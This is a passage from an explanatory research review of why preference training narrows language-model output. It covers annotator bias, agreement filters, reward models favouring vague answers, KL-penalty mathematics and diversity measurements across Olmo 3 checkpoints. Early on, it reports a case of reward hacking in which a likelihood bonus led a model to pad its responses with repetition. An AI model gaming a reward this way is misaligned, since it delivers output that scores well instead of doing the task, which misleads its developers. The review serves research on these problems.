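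So the same measured bias could have a substantial effect or almost none, depending on a training setting. Even the converted numbers are rough, because a reward model's scores may be on a different scale from the regression, and annotators' typicality bias may be stronger or weaker for jokes than for HelpSteer's tasks.

The formula also assumes that annotators always prefer more predictable text. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports an experiment in which 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences of varying probability under a language model. Ratings generally rose with probability but fell for the most probable sentences. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) likewise found that high-quality text tends to be about as surprising as a language model's output is on average, rather than as predictable as possible.

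In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), researchers added a bonus for average likelihood under the reference model to a reward that had only checked whether a response followed instructions. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, because repetition is very easy to predict. People wouldn't call such text typical, so log-probability is a reasonable measure of familiarity only for fairly ordinary text.

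### Predictable text may also be better text

Responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality. HelpSteer's annotators also rated coherence, which the guidelines define as being consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition. Two summaries could contain the same correct facts, but one could be harder to follow because its sentences are garbled. A base model would assign the garbled sentences low probability, and annotators would rightly rate that summary less helpful. The regression's estimate of typicality bias would include this preference.

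Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity as their automatic measure of coherence. Perplexity is $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability per token, so this is the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues use to measure typicality. The dataset includes the coherence ratings, so it would be easy to add them to the regression and see how much of $\alpha$ remains.

Responses in a matched pair may also differ in correctness, because a rating of 3 covers a range of responses and one annotator's rating is a noisy measure. If the more predictable response in a pair is often slightly more correct, $\alpha$ will come out too high. The larger sample contains a hint of such a link. Its $\alpha$ is smaller, but a difference of one standard deviation has a larger effect on the odds, which implies that its pairs differ about twice as much in predictability. Pairs with unequal correctness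 therefore seem to have larger gaps in predictability, though this doesn't establish which response was more predictable.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives a general reason to expect reward and probability to be positively correlated if rewards reflect text quality and the language model is well calibrated. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence of bias toward familiar text unless quality is held constant, and correctness ratings only partly do that.

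Length is another possible explanation. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, and a short text has fewer later tokens to bring down its average surprise. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. They then began scoring each story with its prompt in front, and controlled for length when analysing the judges' choices. Zhang and colleagues' regression has no term for length, although HelpSteer's annotators rated longer responses as somewhat more helpful.

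A predictable response isn't necessarily generic. Many of HelpSteer's prompts supply a text and ask for a summary, a rewrite or a piece of information from it. If the prompt includes a lease and asks when it ends, "31 March" is highly predictable, but it would be wrong for most other leases. For such prompts, a preference for predictable responses may largely be a preference for answers that stick to the document. Such a preference would produce a positive $\alpha$ without making models bland.

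An experiment could avoid most of these problems by varying only the wording. Researchers could write two versions of each response with the same content, length and clarity, one in stock phrases and the other in fresher ones, and ask annotators which they prefer. Matching the clarity would be hard, since a fresh phrase is often a little harder to read.

### Liking familiar text or predicting what others like

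Even if $\alpha$ does reflect a preference for familiar text, that preference may not be the annotators' own. HelpSteer's annotators were about 200 contractors in the United States, whom NVIDIA engaged through Scale AI. They took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and both Scale AI and NVIDIA ran further quality checks.

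Agreement had fewer ways to shape this dataset than it had to shape HelpSteer2. With only one annotator per response, nobody could discard a rating for disagreeing with the others. Wang and colleagues also don't list agreement among the factors that determined pay. But an annotator who knows that two reviewers will check a rating has some reason to give one they would approve. The reviews may also have removed unusual ratings that were sincere. The estimate of 0.57 therefore can't separate liking familiar text from predicting what a reviewer will accept.

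Changing how annotators are paid could help separate the two explanations. If annotators simply like familiar text, $\alpha$ should be positive even when they earn a flat rate and know no one will check their answers. If they are guessing what others will choose, and expect others to like familiar text more than they do, $\alpha$ should rise when a bonus depends on matching others' choices. Both effects could exist at once. Zhang and colleagues used existing ratings and didn't vary pay, so their results fit either explanation.

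Comparing $\alpha$ between existing datasets wouldn't show whether annotators guess at other people's taste for familiar text, because filtering for agreement raises $\alpha$ even if nobody guesses. Keeping only the pairs on which three independent votes agree cubes the odds in favour of the more popular response, which triples their logarithm. An $\alpha$ of 0.57 would become 1.71, and the weight on correctness would triple too. Guessing would instead raise $\alpha$ relative to the weight on correctness, so researchers should compare the ratio of the two weights.

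A good experiment would have at least three groups judge the same pairs: one on flat pay, one with a bonus for matching a peer, and one with an equal bonus for repeating their own earlier choices. The third group is needed because, if Campbell and Goodstein's finding extends to annotators, having money at stake could push people towards the conventional response even if they aren't thinking about their peers. If $\alpha$ rose equally in both bonus groups, guessing what peers would choose would be an unlikely explanation for the rise.

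The researchers could also tell some annotators in the matching group that their peers are published poets. Annotators who expect poets to dislike clichés should then choose fewer clichés, while those who report their own taste should choose as before.

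## How reward models and optimisation enlarge a majority preference

Annotators have no further influence once a developer has collected and filtered their choices. But the reward model and optimisation can still turn a modest preference among them into a very strong one in the language model, whatever caused the preference.

### One score for divided opinion

A reward model gives each response a single number, so it can't represent disagreement between annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the rhyming poem about grief from the earlier example, and 40% choose the poem about the soup in the freezer. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the rhyming poem's reward 0.41 above the other's. The gap would be the same for two thank-you notes that everyone found almost interchangeable, if 60% happened to pick the first. The scores don't distinguish strong opposing tastes from near indifference.

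The model gets the highest average reward by writing the rhyming poem every time. A user who asked for several poems might well want both kinds, but variety earns no reward. Only the KL penalty keeps the other kind in the model's output.

Pairwise comparisons can also favour a compromise that few people like best. Suppose there is a third poem, made of gentle phrases about time and healing. 40% of annotators like the rhyming poem best, 40% like the soup poem best, and both groups put the gentle poem second. The remaining 20% like the gentle poem best and split evenly between the other two. The gentle poem then wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, which tie with each other, so it gets the highest reward. If the reference policy gives the three poems equal probability, the optimal model writes the gentle one 43% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

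Nobody in this example tries to match anyone else. The example assumes that everyone ranks the bland poem second, which seems plausible for inoffensive text but would need checking against real rankings.

### From the annotators' odds to the model's

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Stewart Slocum and two colleagues at MIT, works out what the optimal model does when a share $p$ of annotators prefers A to B. The fitted difference in reward is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing it by $\beta$ and taking the exponential, as the formula for the optimum requires, gives

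$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the model's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the recorded shares. At $\beta = 0.5$, it squares the odds, so a response preferred 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) gets odds of 2.25 and makes up 69% of outputs.

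The table applies this to a pair on which 60% of annotators really prefer A. It uses the filter that collects five votes and keeps three that agree. In the last row, seven in eight annotators who prefer B report A instead, to match their peers.

| How the developer collected the choices | Recorded share for A, and output at β = 1 | Output at β = 0.5 | Output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes, no filter | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
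| Honest votes, agreement filter | 68.3% | 82% | 99.95% |
| Near-complete matching | 95% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

The rows differ because of agreement, and the columns differ because of optimisation. At $\beta = 0.5$, the filter and the optimisation contribute about equally. Either alone would raise A from 60% to just under 70%, and together they raise it to 82%.

Developers typically use a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. In that range, optimisation nearly eliminates B even with honest, unfiltered votes. The filter still makes B much rarer at $\beta = 0.1$ (1 response in 2,100 instead of 1 in 59), but few users would notice the difference. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because it means that filtering for agreement has little noticeable effect on pairs that already have a majority favourite.

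Paying annotators to agree matters more when it changes which response gets the most votes. If 40% of annotators prefer A, optimisation on their honest votes makes A rarer. But if annotators wrongly believe that most others prefer A, paying them to match each other could raise A's share of the votes to 70%, and optimisation at $\beta = 0.5$ would then raise its share of outputs to 84%.

A strict filter can have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. The three-vote unanimity rule cubes the odds, which for this pair is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by three. A developer could cancel this effect by tripling $\beta$, but that would also hold the model closer to the reference policy on everything else.

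Amplifying the majority preference is useful when the minority votes are mistakes. If a fifth of annotators choose the wrong answer to a question, a developer doesn't want the model to be wrong a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random noise. But the same calculation applies to matters of taste. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.01$ uses it about 55 times as often as the other.

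In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used controlled training runs to test whether models move in the direction the formula predicts. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models towards one value and, in some RLHF runs, flipped 25% or 45% of the labels at random to introduce disagreement.

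Across the setups Dierking and colleagues evaluated, the favoured side increasingly dominated the models' answers as training went on. The shift carried over to new topics and to free-form answers, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, especially with weaker regularisation. A little extra training in recognising which answer expresses which view restored most of this ability. The questions concerned values rather than bland writing, but if the result extends to style, asking for a less generic answer might not always work.

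### Reward models and vague answers

Optimisation can enlarge a preference for generic text only if the reward model has learned one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar preference, whether reward models score vague answers above specific ones. It defines a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few concrete ones. In its example, a question asks about the health benefits of exercise. The specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", which is also true of sleep or vegetables.

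To isolate the effect of vagueness, they had a language model rewrite each answer to be vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to be specific again. Because both versions were rewrites, any general side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. They did this for 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the preferred answer.

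Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, which is worse than chance. The reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges all chose the vague answer far more often than people did.

Annotators don't prefer vague answers, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preference in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. They found clear imbalances for other features. For example, when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. But vagueness correlated with human choices about as strongly in the training data as in the new test. The reward models' much stronger preference for vagueness therefore doesn't seem to simply reproduce the annotators' choices.

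One possible explanation is that the reward models had learned to favour broad coverage rather than vagueness itself, and vague answers scored higher because they mention more separate points. The training data includes HelpSteer2, which was filtered for agreement, but the study didn't compare reward models trained with and without such filters. It therefore provides good evidence that reward models can favour generic text, but none that agreement is the cause.

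The preference is also fairly easy to reduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response was vague, made the rejected response vaguer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. Their scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests a developer who relied on that benchmark might never notice the problem.

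### Responses that divide people

Reward models may also be less reliable where opinions differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected an unusually large number of opinions on each response. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared 10 pairs of responses. The researchers then checked how well six leading reward models and four AI judges tracked the average human ratings.

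The correlation dropped substantially for responses that people disagreed about or rated as similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn mainly from examples with high agreement and clear differences in quality. This explanation would fit the filters described earlier, but the team didn't test it by changing the training data.

Some of the drop would occur even with an excellent reward model, because correlations fall when researchers keep only responses of similar quality. A thermometer accurate to within a degree can track the seasons, for example, but it can't reliably rank ten afternoons between 20 and 21 degrees. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the ratings are spread out. The smallest group of disputed responses, the top 2% of 750, contained only 15 responses.

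Still, errors on similar responses matter because optimisation enlarges them too. If a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good responses 0.2 higher, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.1$ writes it about seven times as often as the other, even if no group of annotators prefers it.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how repetitive the language models' own output was by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. When a model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river" and, less often, "time is a weaver".

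Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these measurements overstate the problem. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs with different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so there is still a real effect, but it is smaller than the raw figures suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors form two groups. Of the 2,150 original responses they could check, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

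An amplified preference would produce one dominant metaphor and a scattering of rare ones. The same pattern would appear if the base models already favoured rivers and later training did not change that. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Concentration without biased annotators

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective often calls for a narrow output, even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. They start from the same formula for the optimum and compare two responses:

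$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

A weak KL penalty combined with unequal rewards can concentrate a model's output. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the optimal model produces A about $10^{43}$ times as often as B. The ratio is the same whether the 0.1 reflects human taste, an agreement filter or an error in the reward model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already shown that collapse is unavoidable with no penalty at all.

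*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that with the penalty, the optimal policy gives every response a probability above zero, provided that the reference policy does. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ also meets this condition, and no user would ever see it.

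In the other condition, rewards are equal but reference probabilities are not. This is typical of training on mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. The reward term is then zero, so correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference policy used one method of proof 15 times as often as another, the optimal model will too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be likely, but the correct answers are still as varied among themselves as they were in the reference policy.

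When the reward and the reference policy favour different responses, $\beta$ determines which one the optimal model produces more often. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a specific response, but the reference policy writes a generic one three times as often. The optimal model produces the two equally often when $\beta$ is $0.405/\ln 3$, or about 0.37. With a larger $\beta$, the generic response is more common. At $\beta = 0.1$, the specific one is about 19 times as common as the generic one. A weak penalty therefore reduces variety but can make the output less generic, provided that annotators prefer specific responses and report that preference.

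In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula for the optimum doesn't fully explain this, because with equal rewards the model should have kept the reference policy's proportions and never produced only the less likely number. Something in the learning process seems to have added to the concentration.

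Their remedy changes the reward of every response above a chosen quality threshold, adding more to responses that are less likely under the reference policy. This exactly cancels the differences in reference probability, so the optimal model produces all good responses equally often. It also ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so a 60–40 preference between two good poems would have no effect. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

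The remedy had less effect on creative questions, for which the researchers trained another small model against a reward model. The number of distinct answers averaged 4.0 before training and 3.9 or 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Two versions of the remedy raised the average to 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. By this measure, ordinary training hardly reduced diversity, perhaps because it stopped long before the optimum.

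### How a small lead grows during learning

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation for why models favour some answers over others that earn the same reward. Expected return is the average reward over the model's own responses, weighted by their probability, so a common response influences learning more than a rare one with the same reward.

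Sinha and colleagues prove this for a simplified learner that has one adjustable number per response and always moves in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. If $p_A$ is the current probability of response A, and its advantage $a_A$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

Suppose a model tells two equally good jokes 30% and 20% of the time and writes nonsense the other 50%. Each joke earns 1 and nonsense earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and each joke has an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the more common joke pulls further ahead. Solving the equation for this example gives the jokes shares of 82% and 17% when nonsense has fallen to 1%, and 93% and 7% when it has fallen to 0.1%. The ratio between the jokes has then grown from 3:2 to about 13:1, even though both earn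 the same reward.

Without the nonsense, both jokes would receive exactly the average reward, so their advantages would be zero and the lead would not grow. It grows only while the model still produces worse responses, and it grows more and more slowly as they disappear.

A KL penalty changes the objective under which Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. The penalised objective has a single optimum, at which equally rewarded jokes keep their original proportions, so the simplified learner would eventually return to those proportions. With a weak penalty this may take a long time, and developers may stop training before it happens.

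They also tested the idea with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. In a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. The agent trained with GRPO reached both early on but eventually went almost exclusively to the first. In text, an idea that a model can word in many ways might have a similar advantage over one that needs a particular phrasing.

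Their correction divides each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the group of responses. On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, models trained with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. With the correction, they found 44%, 90% and 61%. No annotator took part in these tasks, so the missing answers can't be due to human taste or agreement. The correction would be harder to use for jokes or essays, because somebody has to decide when two texts count as the same outcome.

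### Controlling variety separately

Slocum and colleagues' remedy for amplification starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs at once:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses, so this term rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model writes things that the reference policy would rarely write, so this term keeps the model close to its starting point. A single $\beta$ sets the strength of both. In Soft Preference Learning, as Slocum and colleagues call their method, the entropy term gets its own weight, $\alpha$, and the optimal model becomes

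$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to the alternative. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary result. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, a 60% preference leads to 60% of outputs. An ordinary $\beta$ of 1 would do that too, but it would also tie the model much more tightly to the reference policy.

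The method can't recover minority preferences that agreement-based feedback has already removed from the data. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives A 68.3% of outputs after the five-vote filter and 95% after near-complete matching. The model could reproduce the real 60–40 split only if developers kept the original votes and annotators reported them honestly.

Proportional shares can also lower quality. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the formula raises reference probabilities to the power 0.1, so a response that was 1,000 times as likely as another is only about twice as likely before accounting for rewards. This makes unusual ideas more likely, but it also makes garbled sentences more likely unless the reward model scores them low enough. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually fell as they increased $\alpha$, and that values between $\beta$ and 1 worked best. They suggest noise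 in the preference data as one reason.

The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes each token more random. In a comparison of this approach with Soft Preference Learning, two sample stories from ordinary DPO about a doctor and a family member both featured a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Raising the temperature produced different stories, but one broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning varied the names and relationships with far fewer errors.

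For a broader test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference data and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature of a DPO model, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

More variety also helped with difficult mathematics, where only one of many attempts has to be correct. On hard grade-school problems, the method's success rate over 128 attempts was 10% higher than ordinary DPO's. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because concentrating on the most likely approach usually solves them. The method also made the models' confidence in multiple-choice answers match their accuracy more closely.

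Dierking and colleagues propose a more direct control, in which the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear and training penalises departures from that mix. In two preliminary tests, this moved the model's answers closer to the target while training still increased the reward on a separate value. However, they prove that the ideal version of their method changes only how often each perspective appears, leaving the distribution of responses within each perspective the same as under ordinary RLHF. A model could therefore express every view in the right proportion and still give the same bland argument each time it expressed a particular view.

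## Diversity loss at each stage of training

If agreement-based feedback is the main reason models repeat themselves, most of the loss of diversity should occur during training on preference pairs. Researchers can check this by sampling a model after each stage of training and measuring how varied its responses are. The result depends partly on the measure, because the same responses can score as diverse on one measure and repetitive on another.

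### Measures of diversity

Suppose you ask a model four times what to give a friend who has just moved house. It answers "Give them a houseplant", "A houseplant would be lovely", "Why not buy a plant?" and "Bake them some bread".

The simplest measure of diversity is the share of word sequences that are distinct. These answers contain 14 two-word sequences, and 13 of them are distinct (only "a houseplant" occurs twice), so the score is 93%. Research versions also count shorter and longer sequences and correct for text length.

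Embedding distance instead measures how much responses differ in meaning, using lists of numbers like those Jiang and colleagues used to compare responses. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is one minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of responses. For simplicity, suppose the three plant answers have identical lists, which are unrelated to the list for the bread answer. Then three of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and the other three have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.5.

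The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It puts them in a table with a row and a column for each response, divides every entry by the number of responses, and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

In this example, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of the two ideas, 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 1.75. Four identical answers would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

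Collision probability is the chance that two independently drawn responses match. Here it is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, and a lower number means more diversity. Long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers use the average similarity between pairs of responses instead.

These measures compare responses to the same prompt only with each other, so none of them detects generic content. They would rate the three generic chess tips from the first section as fairly diverse and the repeated advice about rook endings as having almost no diversity.

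In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured diversity both across prompts and among responses to the same prompt. According to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF reduced both kinds in summarisation but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following. Responses that resemble each other across prompts may be generic, or they may just share a format. The instruction-following result counts against any claim that preference training always narrows output.

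### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its open Olmo 3 models and a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested opinions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times.

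The checkpoints belong to three training lines that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. Their training consisted of SFT on about 2.3 million examples generated by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. Models in the Instruct line answer directly, and their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning.

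The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the figures cover only the final answers.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
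| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of the diversity loss in both model lines that included it. Zhang and colleagues found the same in the model family they tracked.

The Instruct line's SFT began from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Diversity had already fallen 62% at that checkpoint, so the Instruct line's 38% loss means that the second round of SFT restored 24 percentage points. SFT lowered diversity when the examples came from two models and raised it when they came from more sources.

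DPO then removed more than a third of the remaining diversity in the Instruct line (23 points), but only about a tenth in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues think the Think models had little left to lose, and the two lines did end at similar levels. But the DPO data also differed. The Instruct pairs included longer conversations and encouraged concise answers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), which may also have narrowed the output.

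The loss at any one stage therefore depends on what came before it. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the Think line lost 70% at SFT and 8% at DPO, while the Instruct line lost 20% at SFT and 53% at DPO. A researcher who had only the Instruct checkpoints and this task would have attributed most of the loss to DPO.

The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. A language model acting as judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, so the training probably did little to change how the models write. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their training rewarded tasks such as mathematics, code and following precise instructions. None of the 13 checkpoints tests what happens when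 a developer optimises a model against a reward model built from human choices.

### Fewer ideas in more varied words

On stories, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over the whole of training, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models express much the same content in varied wording. Counting word sequences alone would therefore give the misleading impression that training had made the stories far more diverse.

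Lexical variety rose on most of the open-ended tasks but fell on GSM8K and on one set of news summaries. Base models tend to get stuck repeating a phrase, which lowers the count of distinct sequences, so some of the increase may simply mean that the trained models had stopped doing this.

Story writing is the task that best matches the usual complaint about bland models. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, the highest for any task, and the final Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6. SFT again caused most of the diversity loss, removing 56% of the base model's embedding distance in the Think line and 49% in the Instruct line. DPO removed 6% and 9%.

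GPT-4.1 mini, which judged quality, still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This is compatible with the loss of diversity because the judge, like a human annotator, compared only two stories at a time.

The trained models' stories also still contradicted each other, according to a classifier that checks whether one text implies or contradicts another. So the events presumably still differed, even if the stories were similar in kind.

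### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Some loss of diversity is harmless. If a model answers the same arithmetic problem 16 times and makes eight different mistakes, training that removes those mistakes makes its output less diverse but more useful.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. The part of the drop that remains among correct responses is real narrowing. They put this part at 83% for IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and at 57% to 64% for mathematics. For programming problems, it was 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

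These percentages are less certain than they look. The average distances that Karouzos and colleagues publish for the final Think model imply different percentages, about 95% for IFEval, 70% for mathematics and 65% for MBPP, although the order of the tasks is the same. The comparison also includes only prompts with at least two correct responses. The base model had fewer of these, and they were probably the easier ones.

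Stories and opinions have no list of correct answers, so nobody can divide the lost variety into correct and incorrect responses. The IFEval result is the best hint available, since its prompts ask for ordinary writing under constraints such as a word limit. Most of the variety lost on IFEval was among responses that did what the prompt asked.

### Where the training data came from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed 62% of the diversity in the Think line. The SFT examples came from two models, so no annotator chose between responses at this stage. Paying, selecting or filtering annotators for agreement therefore can't have directly caused the loss.

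The same is largely true of the DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs for both lines using delta learning, which pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same method in its experiments, with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 supplying the preferred response and the 0.6-billion-parameter version the rejected one. Nobody has to read either response, because the larger model's is always preferred. The Instruct line also had pairs in which a GPT model chose the preferred response.

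DPO therefore removed almost a quarter of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line, even though there were no human votes to filter. The delta-learning pairs do contain perfect agreement in a sense, because a rule that always prefers the larger model's response produces the same labels as unanimous annotators would. The formula for the optimum amplifies a consistent preference whatever its source.

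Human agreement could still have had an indirect effect. The models that wrote the SFT examples and judged the pairs may themselves have been trained on human preferences. If agreement incentives had made those models blander, Olmo 3 would have learned some of that blandness from them. The Olmo 3 data can't show whether this happened.

### Comparing models with people

If SFT makes a model imitate its examples, varied examples should produce varied output. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by dividing a model's collision probability (the chance that two of its answers to a question match) by that of people who answered the same question. A ratio of 1 means the model is as diverse as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. If people split 50–50 between two answers, two people match half the time. If the model splits 90–10, two of its answers match 82% of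 the time, so the ratio is 1.64.

The study used three large opinion surveys and four small instruction-tuned models. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After SFT on roughly 3,000 or more real answers, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

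On programming problems, before SFT, two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT on human programs moved all four closer to 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed the site's tests.

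Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model can't imitate people closely and still be much less diverse than they are. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers, $q$ is the model's, and $C$ is the collision probability, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

In the proof, a collision is an event that involves two draws, so its probability can differ between people and the model by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Two independent draws have twice the divergence of one, so the bound equals the square root of the single-draw divergence. SFT reduces this divergence, and once it falls to 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

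SFT on few examples can make a model narrower by chance. Suppose people split 50–50 and two models, each trained on a small sample, end up at 70–30 and 30–70. Their average is correct, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5. One of the four models in the survey experiment showed a similar pattern. It began close to the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey after training on a small sample, and came back down with more data. A model that starts with its probability spread too evenly may instead remain too diverse until it has seen enough examples.

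A model can have a ratio of 1 even if its answers are distributed differently from people's. If people split 70–30 and a model splits 30–70, the collision probabilities are identical. The surveys also had many respondents for each question, while ordinary SFT data usually has one response per prompt. Such data provides very little information about how much the answers to a prompt should vary, so the result may not carry over to jokes or essays.

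### What a prompt can still bring out

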